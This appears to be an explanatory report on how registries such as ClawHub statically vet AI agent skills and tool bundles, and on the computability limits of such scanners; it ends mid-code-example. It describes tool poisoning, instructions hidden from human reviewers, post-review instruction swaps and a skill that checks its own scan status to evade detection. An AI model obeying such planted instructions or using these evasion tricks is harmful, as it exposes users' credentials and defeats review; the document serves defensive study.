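# What static review of agent skills and tool bundles can and cannot decide

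## What an agent extension contains and how it is vetted

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program that lets it take actions such as reading and writing files, running commands, sending email and calling online services. People add to what an agent can do by installing *agent extensions*, which third parties write and publish. Most are either *skills*, which are folders of instructions that often come with scripts, or *tool bundles*, which are sets of functions the agent can call. Users find them in *registries*, public catalogues similar to app stores and package indexes. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, held 65,175 skills on 22 June 2026, nearly twice as many as three months earlier.

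An extension usually runs with its user's access to files and accounts, so a bad one can do a lot of harm. Registries try to catch bad extensions before anybody installs them. ClawHub has too many to check by hand, so programs read each upload instead. How much this can reveal depends first on what the upload contains.

### What a skill contains

Agent Skills' *Specification*, the public definition of the format, requires only a folder containing one file, SKILL.md, which opens with a header giving a name and description, followed by instructions in prose. The author may add scripts, reference documents, templates or any other file. An optional header line, `allowed-tools`, lists tools that the agent may use without asking for approval. This line is the closest thing the format has to a permission list, but it is experimental, and the specification does not forbid the agent from using unlisted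 tools.

Skill authors hardly ever declare which capabilities a skill needs. Xiong and Zhang searched ClawHub's skills for twelve kinds of privileged capability, such as running shell commands, accessing the network and reading credentials (passwords, keys, access tokens). Their program looked first for a declaration in the header and then for wording in the text that suggested such a capability. Only 450 of the 153,986 matches came from a declaration. The search found signs of at least one such capability in 85% of the skills it could read, but this is less alarming than it sounds because a web address or a block of shell commands could be enough for a match.

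Most skills contain only prose. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) released the contents of 67,453 skills from the registry. About a fifth had any file besides SKILL.md, and a tenth had code. The other nine tenths are documents addressed to a language model, so the usual tools for analysing programs have little to analyse.

A hypothetical skill turns invoices into an expense sheet. Its instruction file tells the agent to find the user's invoice folder, run a script on it, check the result and tidy up afterwards. The script, about forty lines of Python, opens each file in the folder, picks out the supplier, date and amount, and writes one row per invoice to a spreadsheet. The instruction file also links to a web page of current expense categories, which the agent should read and follow when it fills in the last column.

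Anthropic's *Agent Skills* describes how its model Claude loads such a folder in three stages. At startup the model receives only the name and description of every installed skill, roughly 100 tokens (word fragments) each. When the user asks for the March expenses, the model matches the request to the invoice skill's description and opens SKILL.md, whose text then enters its context window, the text it works from. It loads further files only when the instructions point to them. Scripts are an exception, because the agent runs them and receives their output without the code ever entering the context window. The model that does the invoice job therefore will not ordinarily read the script's forty lines, so anyone who wants to review them has to do so before the job runs.

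What the script *could* do depends on where it runs. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a skill has the same network access as any other program on the user's computer. Through Anthropic's API, the same skill runs in a sealed container with no network access. Xiong and Zhang therefore distinguish three layers: what a skill declares, what the host program permits, and what happens in a particular run. A registry that reviews an upload can read what the skill declares but has to guess at the other two.

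### What a tool bundle contains

A tool bundle offers the agent functions, such as searching a mailbox or creating a calendar entry. Each function comes with a name, a prose description and a list of inputs. Many bundles use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). The agent's program connects to a server, which is a program that holds the tools. Servers can also supply data and ready-made prompts (Model Context Protocol, *Overview*, 2026).

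An agent chooses a tool by reading the tools' descriptions, so a description also works as an instruction. Koc and colleagues point to an attack that exploits this, *tool poisoning*, in which an author plants a directive in the description of a harmless-looking tool.

Developers can attach *annotations* to a tool, which are short hints about whether it only reads, can destroy something, or reaches outside systems. The defaults are cautious, so a tool without annotations is assumed to be able to change things, as the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explained in a March 2026 post. But the hints come from the same developer whose tool is being vetted, and the November 2025 specification from the Model Context Protocol (2025) directs implementers to distrust annotations unless they trust the server. The specification also requires the user's consent before any tool call, but acknowledges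 that the protocol cannot enforce this. A server may also run on its developer's own computers, in which case a registry can review the tool descriptions but not the code.

Skills and tool bundles both depend on outside code and content. Scripts import libraries, instructions link to pages, and servers call other servers. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, a study by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues from the security company Snyk, found that 2.9% of ClawHub's skills relied on remote content that can steer the agent at run time. One skill, for the website moltbook.com, had the agent check for a new version on every run and replace the skill's instructions with newly downloaded ones. Whoever controls the server hosting those instructions can change the skill after it has passed review.

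### From upload to verdict on ClawHub

ClawHub's vetting has changed several times in a year. In the first version, which OpenClaw described in February 2026, the registry published a skill and had VirusTotal scan it in the background. The registry automatically approved the skill if the result was benign, left it available with a warning if the result was suspicious, and blocked it if the result was malicious.

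ClawHub now checks a release before publishing it. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, ClawHub confirms that the uploader may publish under the chosen name, validates the name, version and files, and stores the release as pending. Automated security checks then run on that exact set of files. Nobody can find the release in search or install it until the checks finish. If they find malicious content, fail repeatedly or run out of time, ClawHub does not publish the release.

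By June 2026, the decision drew on three scanners. ClawHub's own static analysis searches text and code for patterns, such as a dangerous system call or a password left in a file. VirusTotal collects results on the bundled files from about seventy antivirus engines and reputation services, so it is best at detecting known malware. NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, which is made for skills, checks the files against 64 patterns, including invisible characters, code that collects passwords, and abilities that the code uses but the header does not declare. An optional second stage uses a language model to assess context and intent. SkillSpector does not run the files, and it cannot analyse compiled or encrypted code or text inside images.

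The three results go to ClawScan, which at that point was an agent built on OpenAI's Codex. OpenClaw explained that ClawScan weighs them together with the skill's origin, metadata and moderation history, and returns a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. Among the 67,453 skills that Koc and colleagues studied, it rated 61.9% clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious. The scanners seldom flagged the same skills, which is one reason to have an agent weigh their results. ClawScan rates a skill suspicious, without implying that it is malicious, when unclear disclosure, broad authority or risky defaults mean that someone should review it before trusting it.

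According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the judge mainly checks whether a skill's name, summary, requested authority and actual content match what users would reasonably expect. A skill that publishes to a company's website has a lot of power, but ClawScan does not count this against it if the skill discloses that power and needs it. The current audit page therefore shows a status (pass, review, warn or malicious) separately from a risk level, which rates how much the skill could affect if used as intended.

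The set of scanners also keeps changing. The current version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits* page lists SkillSpector, a scanner called A.I.G from the Chinese company Tencent, and ClawScan's own risk analysis. An earlier copy also listed VirusTotal. In July, OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) listed SkillSpector, the built-in pattern scanner and a GPT-5.5 judge as the configuration that matched production. Any measurement of ClawHub's scanning therefore applies only to the version in use that month. ClawHub also recently began refusing any skill that contains a compiled Python file, because A.I.G cannot yet inspect such files.

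According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub can hide a listing or ban the publisher's account after a bad verdict. If ClawHub blocks an upload, the publisher can download the scan results, fix the problem and submit a new version. Honest authors need this option because scanners make mistakes, but an attacker can presumably use the same results to learn which lines to rewrite.

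### What other platforms check

The checks that GitHub documents for *gh skill publish* cover only form. They test whether the skill's name follows the naming rules and matches the folder, and whether the required header fields are present.

Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* describes a scan for organisations on its Enterprise plan. The scan is on by default for those that had not chosen a setting before 2 October 2026. Claude reviews each third-party skill or plugin that a member uploads or edits and returns pass, warn or fail, mostly within two minutes. A fail blocks the upload unless someone with the right permission overrides it. The scan leaves out MCP servers and anything the organisation had already installed. Anthropic says the scan looks for extensions built to misuse their access and will not catch one that does something unwanted but was not built with malicious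 intent.

Anthropic asks developers of software in its public directory for a test account with sample data and at least three working examples, so its reviewers can try a tool as well as read about it. Directory listings such as Anthropic's *GoPlus AgentGuard* (2026) still carry a notice that Anthropic does not control which tools developers offer and cannot verify how they will work.

### Reading, running and counting

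*Static review* means judging an extension by reading it, without letting an agent use it. For example, in May ClawHub (2026) posted an audit of a skill called Clawhub Manager. It warned that a script presented as a security test could trigger a real publication, and noted that ClawScan "does not execute the skill or run runtime probes". A *scanner* is a program that does static review. It is rule-based if it matches patterns and model-based if a language model reads the files. SkillSpector can be both.

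*Behaviour testing* means running the extension, usually in a sandbox (a sealed-off computer), and judging what it does. For the invoice skill, a tester might create fake invoices and a decoy password file, have an agent use the skill, and watch which files it opens and where it connects.

A *syntactic property* is a fact about the text of an extension, such as "SKILL.md has a name field". A *semantic property* is a fact about what the extension does when it runs, such as "it never sends the password file". Either kind can hold without the other. For example, a script can contain the word "password" and do nothing with it, or send the password file without containing the word.

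A property is *decidable* if some algorithm stops with the correct yes-or-no answer for every possible input. "Contains a file ending in .pyc" (a compiled Python file) is decidable because a program can list the files and check their names. Since the definition requires an algorithm that works for *every* input, a competent reviewer may settle a semantic question about one forty-line script in five minutes even when no algorithm can settle it for all scripts.

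Where a scanner can only estimate, four numbers describe how well it does. Imagine a registry of 10,000 skills, 100 of them bad.

- *Base rate* is the share of all extensions that are bad, here 1%.
- *Sensitivity* is the share of bad ones that the scanner flags. If it flags 90 of the 100, that is 90%.
- *Specificity* is the share of good ones that it passes. If it passes 9,405 of the 9,900, that is 95%.
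- *Precision* is the share of flags that are right. The scanner has raised 90 correct flags and 495 false ones, so precision is 90/585, or about 15%.

If about 1% of skills are malicious, a scanner that flags 90% of them and passes 95% of the rest is still wrong in about five of every six alarms. Nobody knows the true base rate on ClawHub. The estimate is 0.3% based on the registry's own verdicts in the Koc dataset. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed by hand that 76 of 3,984 skills, or 1.9%, were malicious, and considered that an undercount.

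### Five questions about the invoice skill

A user about to install the invoice skill wants to know whether it is safe. That question is too vague to test, but it can be split into questions of quite different kinds.

- Q1: Does it contain invisible characters or compiled files? This is a question about the text and the file list, nothing else.
- Q2: Can the script ever send a credentials file over the network? "Ever" takes in every folder, every date and every input.
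- Q3: Is everything that will run inside the bundle? For an agent, prose that it follows counts as something that runs, and the page of expense categories sits on someone else's server.
- Q4: Would an agent following it delete files the user wants kept? The instruction to tidy up afterwards might mean closing a spreadsheet to one model and emptying the folder to another.
- Q5: Does it do what its description says? OpenClaw's documentation for ClawScan uses a test skill that fails here, written by the security firm Trail of Bits: it claims to summarise a CSV file and also prints every environment variable, which is where many programs keep their keys.

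Several obstacles can prevent a reviewer from answering a question, and people who argue about scanners often confuse them. There may be no algorithm. Rice's theorem (1953) rules one out for questions like Q2 when they cover all possible programs. An algorithm may exist but be too slow, as when a script misbehaves on a single secret 128-bit value and no known method is faster than trying all 2^128 values. The information may also be missing from the bundle, as with the web page in Q3, which its owner can edit later, or the user's wishes in Q4.

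Reviewers may also have no agreed definition of "malicious", so two careful reviewers with the same facts can reach different verdicts. Koc and colleagues describe a browser-automation skill that openly promotes ways around CAPTCHAs and bot detection. ClawHub classified it as "malicious", although it hides nothing from the person who installs it and, judging by its description, could pass Q5.

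## What computability theory rules out

No algorithm can correctly decide for every script whether it can ever send a credentials file over the network (Q2). A perfect checker for Q2 could also solve the *halting problem*, the problem of deciding whether a given program P eventually stops when it runs on a given input x. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves the halting problem.

### From halting to sending a file

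Running P cannot always establish whether it stops. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) explains why. If P is still running after a million steps, it may yet stop at step 1,000,001. A tester could also check whether the machine's entire state ever repeats, which would show that P loops forever. But this check misses programs that run forever without repeating a state, such as one that keeps counting upwards.

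Turing's argument shows that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose such a program exists, and call it HALTS. We could then write another program, TWIST, that takes the text of a program, uses HALTS to check whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. When TWIST runs on its own text, it loops forever if HALTS returns "stops", and it stops if HALTS returns "runs forever". HALTS is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. The proof does not depend on how HALTS works, so it applies to every possible method.

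To get from here to Q2, take any program P and any input x, and write a script with two steps:

1. Run P on x inside an interpreter that has no network access.
2. Send the credentials file.

The script runs P in an interpreter because P might otherwise send the file itself, and the argument would fail. Evans prevents the same problem in a proof about viruses by redirecting everything P writes to a temporary copy of the file system. The script therefore sends the file exactly when P halts on x. Nothing else, including the invoice folder and the date, affects whether it sends the file, so the word "ever" in Q2 makes no difference here.

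A perfect checker for Q2 would therefore solve the halting problem, because we could learn whether P halts on x by writing the script and giving it to the checker without running it. No program can solve the halting problem, so no perfect checker for Q2 exists.

### Rice's theorem

Very little in this proof depends on credentials files. Rice's theorem generalises it to nearly every question about what programs compute. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) states the theorem in terms of sets, where a property is the set of programs that have it. Two programs compute the same function if, on every input, either both stop with the same output or both run forever. Let C be a set of programs that contains both or neither of any two programs that compute the same function. Then C is decidable only if it is empty or contains every program.

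In Rice's theorem, a property is "semantic" if any two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. "Has fewer than fifty lines" is not semantic, because anyone can pad a script with useless lines without changing what it computes. "Contains a compiled file" is not semantic either. "Finishes within a thousand steps on an empty folder" describes how a program runs, but it is also not semantic, because a fast program and a slow one can compute the same function. A checker can decide this property by running the program on an empty folder for a thousand steps.

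"Non-trivial" excludes properties that every program has or that no program has. For example, no program solves the halting problem, so a checker for the property "solves the halting problem" can return "no" every time and be right.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, which follows the same plan as the proof for Q2. Suppose a program that never stops lacks the property, and pick a program q that has it. (If the never-stopping program has the property, pick a q that lacks it and reverse the two conclusions below.) Given P and x, build a program that first runs P on x and then does whatever q does. If P halts, the new program computes the same function as q and so has the property. If P runs forever, the new program never stops and so lacks it. A checker for the property would therefore solve the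 halting problem.

Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem covers the output a program returns, not what it does along the way, such as sending a file. An honest invoice script and a dishonest one could return the same spreadsheet. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, closes this gap by judging programs on everything an observer can see them do, including forbidden operations and published values. Suppose a rule depends only on visible behaviour, and permits some programs and forbids others. It must either permit or forbid the program that never visibly does anything, and some program q gets the opposite verdict. For any program P and input x, we can build a new program that silently runs P on x and then behaves like q. The new program gets the same verdict as q exactly when P halts on x, so an algorithm that could apply the rule to every program would solve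 the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

### Cohen's contradictory virus

Antivirus researchers faced this problem forty years before skill registries did. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that alters other programs to include a copy of itself, which may differ from the original. Suppose a detector D always decides correctly whether a program is a virus. Cohen's *contradictory virus* runs D on its own text and infects other files only if D returns "not a virus". Either answer D gives about this program is therefore wrong, so no detector can be correct for every program.

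In 1991, Franz Steinparz found a small gap in Cohen's argument, which works only if the detector D is not itself a virus. Selçuk, Orhan and Batur recount his objection in *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*. The contradictory virus runs D as part of its own execution. If D infects files whenever it runs, the contradictory virus infects files too, whatever D returns, so D can correctly call it a virus. Such a detector would be undesirable in practice, but the proof was meant to cover all detectors.

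Cohen had already given a more formal proof in 1989, by reduction from the halting problem, as in the proof for Q2. In a reduction, the program under examination runs P before it misbehaves and does not need to run the detector, so Steinparz's objection about whether the detector infects anything does not apply.

These results do not rule out a detector for one particular virus that analysts have already captured and taken apart. Cohen thought analysts could write one. The example virus in the 1987 paper begins with the line 1234567, and Cohen noted that a scanner could refuse to run any file that begins this way.

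Chess and White (2000), in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, showed that some viruses have no error-free detector. Each copy of their example virus, W, has a slot that holds a small subroutine. When a copy runs, it applies the subroutine to its own text. If the subroutine returns "true", the copy exits. Otherwise, it replaces the subroutine with a random program and spreads.

Any program can appear in the slot, including any detector C for W. If C flags the copy that has C in its slot, that copy exits without spreading, so it is not a virus and C has raised a false alarm. If C passes the copy, it spreads, and C has missed an instance of W. This holds even if the analysts have a sample of W and understand it completely. It also holds if C is allowed to mistake other viruses for W, because the copy that exits is not infected with anything. In an appendix, Chess and White give a version that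 does not need random numbers and instead works through all possible programs by serial number.

Cohen proved that for every detector there is a virus it gets wrong, while Chess and White proved that there is a single virus that every detector gets wrong. Juan Tapiador explains this difference in the order of quantifiers in 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024).

Chess and White did not think this mattered much in practice. C fails on a program that contains nearly all of a working virus but exits before spreading, and no user would complain about a scanner that flagged it. Their result conflicts with Cohen's remark about particular viruses only if "detect" means "detect with no false alarms". Cohen's own detector does not meet that standard, since a harmless file could also begin with 1234567.

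### Triggers, packed code and updates

Several questions narrower than "is it malicious?" are also undecidable, and Selçuk and colleagues collect the proofs.

No tool can decide for every program whether it contains behaviour that waits for a *trigger*, such as a date, a system event or a command from the network. David Brumley and colleagues observed in 2008 that the trigger can be anything, including the end of some other computation. A program could send a file once that computation halts, for example, so a tool that found every trigger would solve the halting problem.

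Another limit concerns code that unpacks itself. A script can carry a long string of meaningless-looking letters, decode it when it runs, and execute the result. Paul Royal and colleagues (2006) proved, by reduction from the halting problem, that no algorithm can decide in general whether a program run on a given input will ever execute another program that it carries as data. Whether cryptography can also hide the contents of such a string is a question for obfuscation theory.

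Registries could review updates more easily if they only had to check that the new version behaves like the approved one. Cohen's 1987 paper also rules out a general method for this. For any proposed equivalence checker, one can write two programs that each run the checker on the pair of them and then make its answer wrong. If it returns "equivalent", one program prints 1 and the other prints 0. If it returns "different", neither prints anything, so they behave identically.

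Most skills on ClawHub have no code, but these limits can still apply to them because an instruction file can make an agent run programs. Franco and Gershenson analyse an agent that asks for a tool p to run on x, waits for the result, and then asks for a dangerous program q, so it makes the dangerous request exactly when p halts on x. Two sentences in a SKILL.md file could set this up. Restricting the agent to a list of approved tools does not remove the problem if the list includes a general-purpose interpreter, such as Python, because the agent can request only approved tools and still pass the dangerous program to the interpreter as data.

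For most prose skills, though, the bigger difficulty is the missing information in Q4, which unlimited computing power would not supply.

### Confirming "it does" and confirming "it never does"

A "yes" answer to Q2 is much easier to establish than a "no". Suppose the script does send the file, for some folder on some date. Folders, dates and network replies can all be written as finite strings, so a tester can number every possible input. The tester runs the script for one step on the first input, then two steps on each of the first two inputs, then three steps on each of the first three, and so on. Every input eventually gets as many steps as it needs, so the tester will see the script send the file. Anyone can then check the answer by repeating the run with the same input and number of steps.

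If the script never sends the file, the same search runs forever without giving an answer. No procedure can eventually confirm every true "never". If one could, a reviewer could alternate between running it and running the search for a violation. One of the two would always finish, so the reviewer could answer Q2 correctly for every script, which is impossible because the halting problem is undecidable.

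Pérez-Acle gives the example of a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture states that there is no such number, so the program is harmless if and only if the conjecture is true. The conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. Pérez-Acle ran the program for up to a million steps, checking every even number up to 2,000,004, and it never performed the forbidden action. A similar program built on a false conjecture, that every square is below one million, did so at step 1,001.

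Some requirements are worse than Q2, because neither answer is confirmable in general. Pérez-Acle proves this for a form of confidentiality and for responsiveness. Applied to the invoice script, the results look like this:

| Requirement | Is every violation confirmable? | Is compliance always confirmable? |
|---|---|---|
| It never sends the credentials file | Yes | No |
| What it publishes is the same whichever of two secrets it receives | No | No |
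| It eventually finishes, whatever folder it receives | No | No |

A leak sometimes shows only as a line missing from one of two outputs, and an observer cannot tell whether the line is missing or late. Test runs cannot confirm responsiveness, because a script that succeeds on a thousand folders may fail on the next, and they cannot always refute it, because a script that seems stuck may only be slow. Q5 is whether a skill does what its description promises. If "turns invoices into an expense sheet" means that the skill will produce a sheet from any folder, Q5 includes a responsiveness requirement and is in this sense harder than Q2.

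Evidence of this kind can confirm a fact about visible behaviour only if some finite record of that behaviour settles it. For example, a log can confirm that a script sent a file, since nothing the script does later can undo that, but it cannot confirm that the script will never send the file, since the script could send it after the log ends.

A certifier can still clear many safe programs. But for any certifier that never makes a mistake, Pérez-Acle shows how to construct a safe program that it will not clear. The program searches for a valid certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A certifier that never makes a mistake cannot issue that certificate, so the search never ends and the program never performs the action. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple certifiers, and each was about 940 characters longer than the corresponding certifier.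 Anyone who trusts the certifier can conclude from this argument that the program is safe, even though the certifier cannot prove it.

### Finite machines and hard problems

All of these proofs assume that programs have unlimited time and memory. Real computers have neither, and Q2 is decidable for them. A machine with a fixed amount of memory has a fixed number of possible states. If it runs for more steps than it has states and receives nothing from outside while running, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. A checker could therefore run the script for that many steps on each possible input and then give a definite answer.

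The number of steps makes this impractical. One kilobyte of memory is 8,192 bits, which allows 2^8192 possible states. That number has 2,467 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits. Evans says the simplest computers on sale have at least 16 kilobytes of memory, and the number of states for 16 kilobytes has about 39,000 digits.

Asking only whether a script misbehaves within T steps does not allow a shortcut either. Running the script for T steps answers the question for any one input, and Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right cannot be much faster in the worst case. The proof uses a script that runs the checker on the script's own text and then does the opposite of the checker's prediction. If the checker finished well within T steps, the script would have enough steps left to do this, and the prediction would be wrong.

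In a simulation, Pérez-Acle wrote one such program against each of eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full limit was right every time. The other seven, including one that ran the program for half the limit and one that searched its text for the forbidden instruction, were wrong every time. So a static review that is much faster than a timed run on every script must sometimes be wrong or give no answer. The timed question also differs from Q2, because a script passes if it waits until step T+1 to execute the forbidden instruction.

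Checking an agent's safety can be impractical even when it is decidable. Franco and Gershenson consider an agent that remembers only a limited number of tool outputs, each of limited size, and whose tools always finish. They also make the generous assumption that a checker can apply their definition of "dangerous program". The agent's safety is then decidable, because it must eventually stop or return to an earlier context. But if it remembers ten outputs, each a number from 0 to 999, their bound on how long that could take is about 10^30 rounds, or more than 30 trillion years at a billion rounds a second. Reading the agent's description instead of running it does not avoid the difficulty in general, because the problem is *PSPACE-complete*. This means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but no limit on time, and nobody knows a fast way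 to solve it.

Spinellis (2003), in *Reliable Identification of Bounded-Length Viruses Is NP-Complete*, showed that reliably recognising the mutations of one known virus of limited length, in a known environment, is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an *NP-complete* problem, but no known method finds solutions quickly in every case. The classic example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true.

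Spinellis designed a virus that carries a Boolean formula, a counter and a flag. Each new generation reads the counter as a list of true and false values, tries them in the formula, sets the flag if the formula comes out true, and adds one to the counter. With N variables, the virus has tried every combination after 2^N generations. A detector given a file with the same formula, the counter at its maximum and the flag set must decide whether the file descends from the original virus. It does if and only if some combination makes the formula true. A fast and perfectly reliable detector would therefore be a fast method for satisfiability.

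Selçuk and colleagues list other bounded problems with the same outcome. Jean-Marie Borello and Ludovic Mé proved that deciding whether one program is a rewritten variant of another is NP-complete for a class of viruses that rewrite their own code. Denis Bueno and colleagues proved that unpacking under a time limit is also NP-complete.

NP-completeness describes the worst case for a method that must never be wrong. Spinellis points out that a detector could report every file with the virus's general structure, whatever its flag and counter contain. It would run in time proportional to the length of the file and raise a few false alarms that hardly anyone would encounter. In *Detecting Undetectable Metamorphic Viruses*, Venkatachalam and Stamp tested a similar approach on viruses they generated, of a type for which reliable static detection is known to be NP-complete. Popular antivirus scanners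 missed these viruses, as expected, but a statistical detector that was also static caught them easily.

### One procedure for all programs

The theorems rule out a single procedure that is right about every program, but they do not show that any particular skill is beyond analysis. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and finishes. This program belongs to the set of all programs, to which Rice's theorem applies, but anyone can see what it will do.

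Q2 is technically always decidable for one skill or any finite collection of skills. A correct table of yes and no answers exists for the 65,175 skills that were on ClawHub in June, and a program that looked up answers in it would be a perfect checker for those skills, but somebody would first have to fill in the table. Franco and Gershenson prove that no general algorithm can fill in such tables for collections of every size. For a given skill, a reviewer may find the answer quickly, after a lot of work, or not at all, for example if the script acts only after finding a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture.

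Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. An 8-step test missed 30% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, while a 128-step test missed no unsafe programs of any length. Unsafe random programs therefore mostly reveal themselves early. But people who write malicious skills do not choose instructions at random and can delay the bad behaviour as long as they like, so these rates cannot be used to estimate how many malicious skills a short test would catch.

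The theorems also allow a checker to answer "don't know". In 2005, Mihai Christodorescu and colleagues built a tool that compares programs with templates of malicious behaviour and answers "yes" or "don't know". The general matching problem is undecidable, but according to Selçuk and colleagues, the tool recognised all fourteen variants of the Netsky and Bagle email worms in a test. It missed all seven variants of a third worm, Sober, because of a gap in the prototype. Brumley's group built a tool that found the trigger in every real malware sample they tried, taking 2 to 28 minutes per sample.

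A checker can also use a *sound analysis*, which never passes a program that breaks the rule but rejects some safe ones. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) presents one for skills. *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result* (Bergstra and Ponse, 2004) instead changes the question, replacing virus detection with "risk assessment of security hazards", which is decidable for a large class of program behaviours. A monitor that blocks a forbidden action when a program attempts it does not need to predict the program's behaviour.

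These results do not resolve the disagreement over what "malicious" means, because the proofs assume an exact definition. Under Cohen's definition, a compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus. Evans mentions a program that replaces the advertisements in web pages, which could be malware, an ad blocker the owner wants, or a trade-off the owner has knowingly accepted. Reviewers would still have to settle such cases even if Q2 were easy.

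### Scanners built on language models

These limits apply to scanners based on language models as well as to pattern scanners. A model-based scanner is a program that performs arithmetic on its input and returns a verdict, and the theorems cover every program, whether a person wrote its rules or training produced them.

Models usually choose their words partly at random, but this does not help either. Suppose a randomised scanner gave the right verdict on every program with probability at least two thirds. An ordinary program could work through the possible random choices and return the verdict that most of them produce. It would be right every time, which is impossible.

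It is less clear how much this matters for a real scanner. In Pérez-Acle's construction, the program that is sure to defeat a given checker has to contain a copy of it, so the program is about as long as the checker. If the checker is a large language model, the program would have to include all of the model's weights, and people are unlikely to upload a script like that to ClawHub.

A skill doesn't need its own copy of the scanner if it can look up the scan result. ClawHub shows scan results on a public page, so a skill could read its own page and send the credentials file only if the status is "pass". Those few lines would be a working version of Cohen's contradictory virus. They would also be easy to deal with, because a reviewer who noticed them would reject the skill. The rejection would be a false alarm only in the formal sense that the rejected skill would never send the file.

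## What static review can settle exactly or safely

Rice's theorem rules out a perfect checker for what programs do, but a reviewer can still get dependable answers in three ways. The reviewer can ask about a skill's text instead of its behaviour, use a checker whose only mistakes are to reject safe skills, or accept only skills written in a language that is easy to check.

### Questions about the text

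Q1, about invisible characters and compiled files, is decidable because a program can answer it without error in one pass through the files, given a list of the characters that count as invisible. The other checks in this table are just as reliable, but each allows only a limited conclusion about what the skill will do.

| Check | What a match establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A file's hash (a fingerprint computed from its contents) is on a list of known malware | The file is identical to one that analysts have flagged | Changing one byte changes the hash, so a file that is not on the list may still be malware |
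| Invisible characters | The file contains characters that most screens do not show | They may be innocent, since Persian spelling and many emoji need them |
| Compiled files | The skill includes code that nobody can read as source | The code may be harmless, and a skill without compiled files may download one |
| Literal web addresses | These addresses appear in the text | Perhaps nothing contacts them, and a script can assemble other addresses when it runs |
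| Pinned versions | The installer will request exactly this version of a library | The version may be unsafe, and the library may load others that are not pinned |
| Declared permissions | The author has declared these needs | The skill may use more, unless the host program blocks whatever the author did not declare |
| Functions such as Python's `eval` and `exec`, which run text as code | The script names such a function | It may never call it, and a script can reach the same function under another name |

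A hash match is strong enough evidence to act on automatically. VirusTotal's (2026) integration for agents such as OpenClaw can block a file only if VirusTotal has already flagged its exact hash. The integration also recognises compiled files by type and uploads them for analysis, but it never automatically uploads scripts or Markdown, which most skills consist of.

Invisible characters are one of several ways to hide an instruction from a human reader. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on 35,878 submitted skills, 6,637 of which VirusTotal had classified as malicious. In 90 of the malicious skills, a person viewing the skill in a browser or editor would not see the malicious instruction, but an agent loading the raw file would. Most of the 90 put the instruction far below the apparent end of the document, and 28 put it in a part of the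 file that web pages do not display. Only six used invisible characters. A reviewer who asked only Q1 would have missed most of the hidden instructions.

Static review can determine exactly whether the raw text differs from what a person sees, once somebody specifies how the page is displayed. VirusTotal recommends reading the raw file to its end, and removing invisible characters and long blank stretches before running any scanner. Otherwise, invisible characters can interrupt a phrase that a rule searches for, and a scanner that truncates long files may never reach the last line.

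These checks are easy to run but would not catch much. The 90 skills that hid content were only 1.4% of the malicious ones, although VirusTotal regards its counts as lower bounds. In 62% of the malicious skills, there was no malicious code, only instructions in ordinary language. Such instructions are easy to find, but checking their characters cannot determine whether they are malicious.

A registry can also ban a kind of code outright. ClawHub refuses compiled Python files without having to predict what any of them would do. This burdens honest authors, who have to supply source code instead. Bans on obfuscated code follow the same reasoning, though "obfuscated" is much harder to define than "compiled".

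### Rejecting whatever might be unsafe

A checker can enforce an undecidable rule by enforcing a stricter one that is decidable. In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider give the example of a rule that programs must eventually stop. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program obeys this rule, but a checker can reject any program that does not stop within 100 steps. Every program it accepts then obeys the original rule, though it also rejects a harmless program that needs 101 steps.

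In 1977, Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed *abstract interpretation*, a general theory of such checkers. The checker works through the program using descriptions of values instead of actual values. Suppose the only descriptions are "negative", "zero", "positive" and "any number". A positive number times a negative one is negative. A positive number plus a negative one could be negative, zero or positive, so the checker describes the sum as "any number". Each description must cover every value the variable could have in a real run, so if the checker finds no violation, no real run contains one.

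When the program reaches an `if`, the checker usually follows both branches and merges the results. It goes through a loop repeatedly until the descriptions stop changing. With four descriptions this takes only a few rounds, even if the real loop would run forever. Some checkers use ranges of numbers, which could keep growing from "0 to 1" to "0 to 2" and beyond. After a while, these checkers jump to "0 or more". The checker therefore always finishes, but each merge and jump discards detail, so it will report possible violations in some safe programs.

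*Taint analysis* applies this idea to the movement of data. *Semia* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as tracking data from *sources* to *sinks*, which are operations that could do damage, unless the data passes through a *sanitiser* that makes it harmless. For Q2, the source is the credentials file and the sinks are the functions that send something over the network. The analysis labels everything that might contain data from the source as "tainted".

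Suppose the invoice script begins with these six lines. They load a key to unlock the spreadsheet later and look up exchange rates for the user's currency.

```python
settings = {}
settings["key"] = read_file("credentials.txt")
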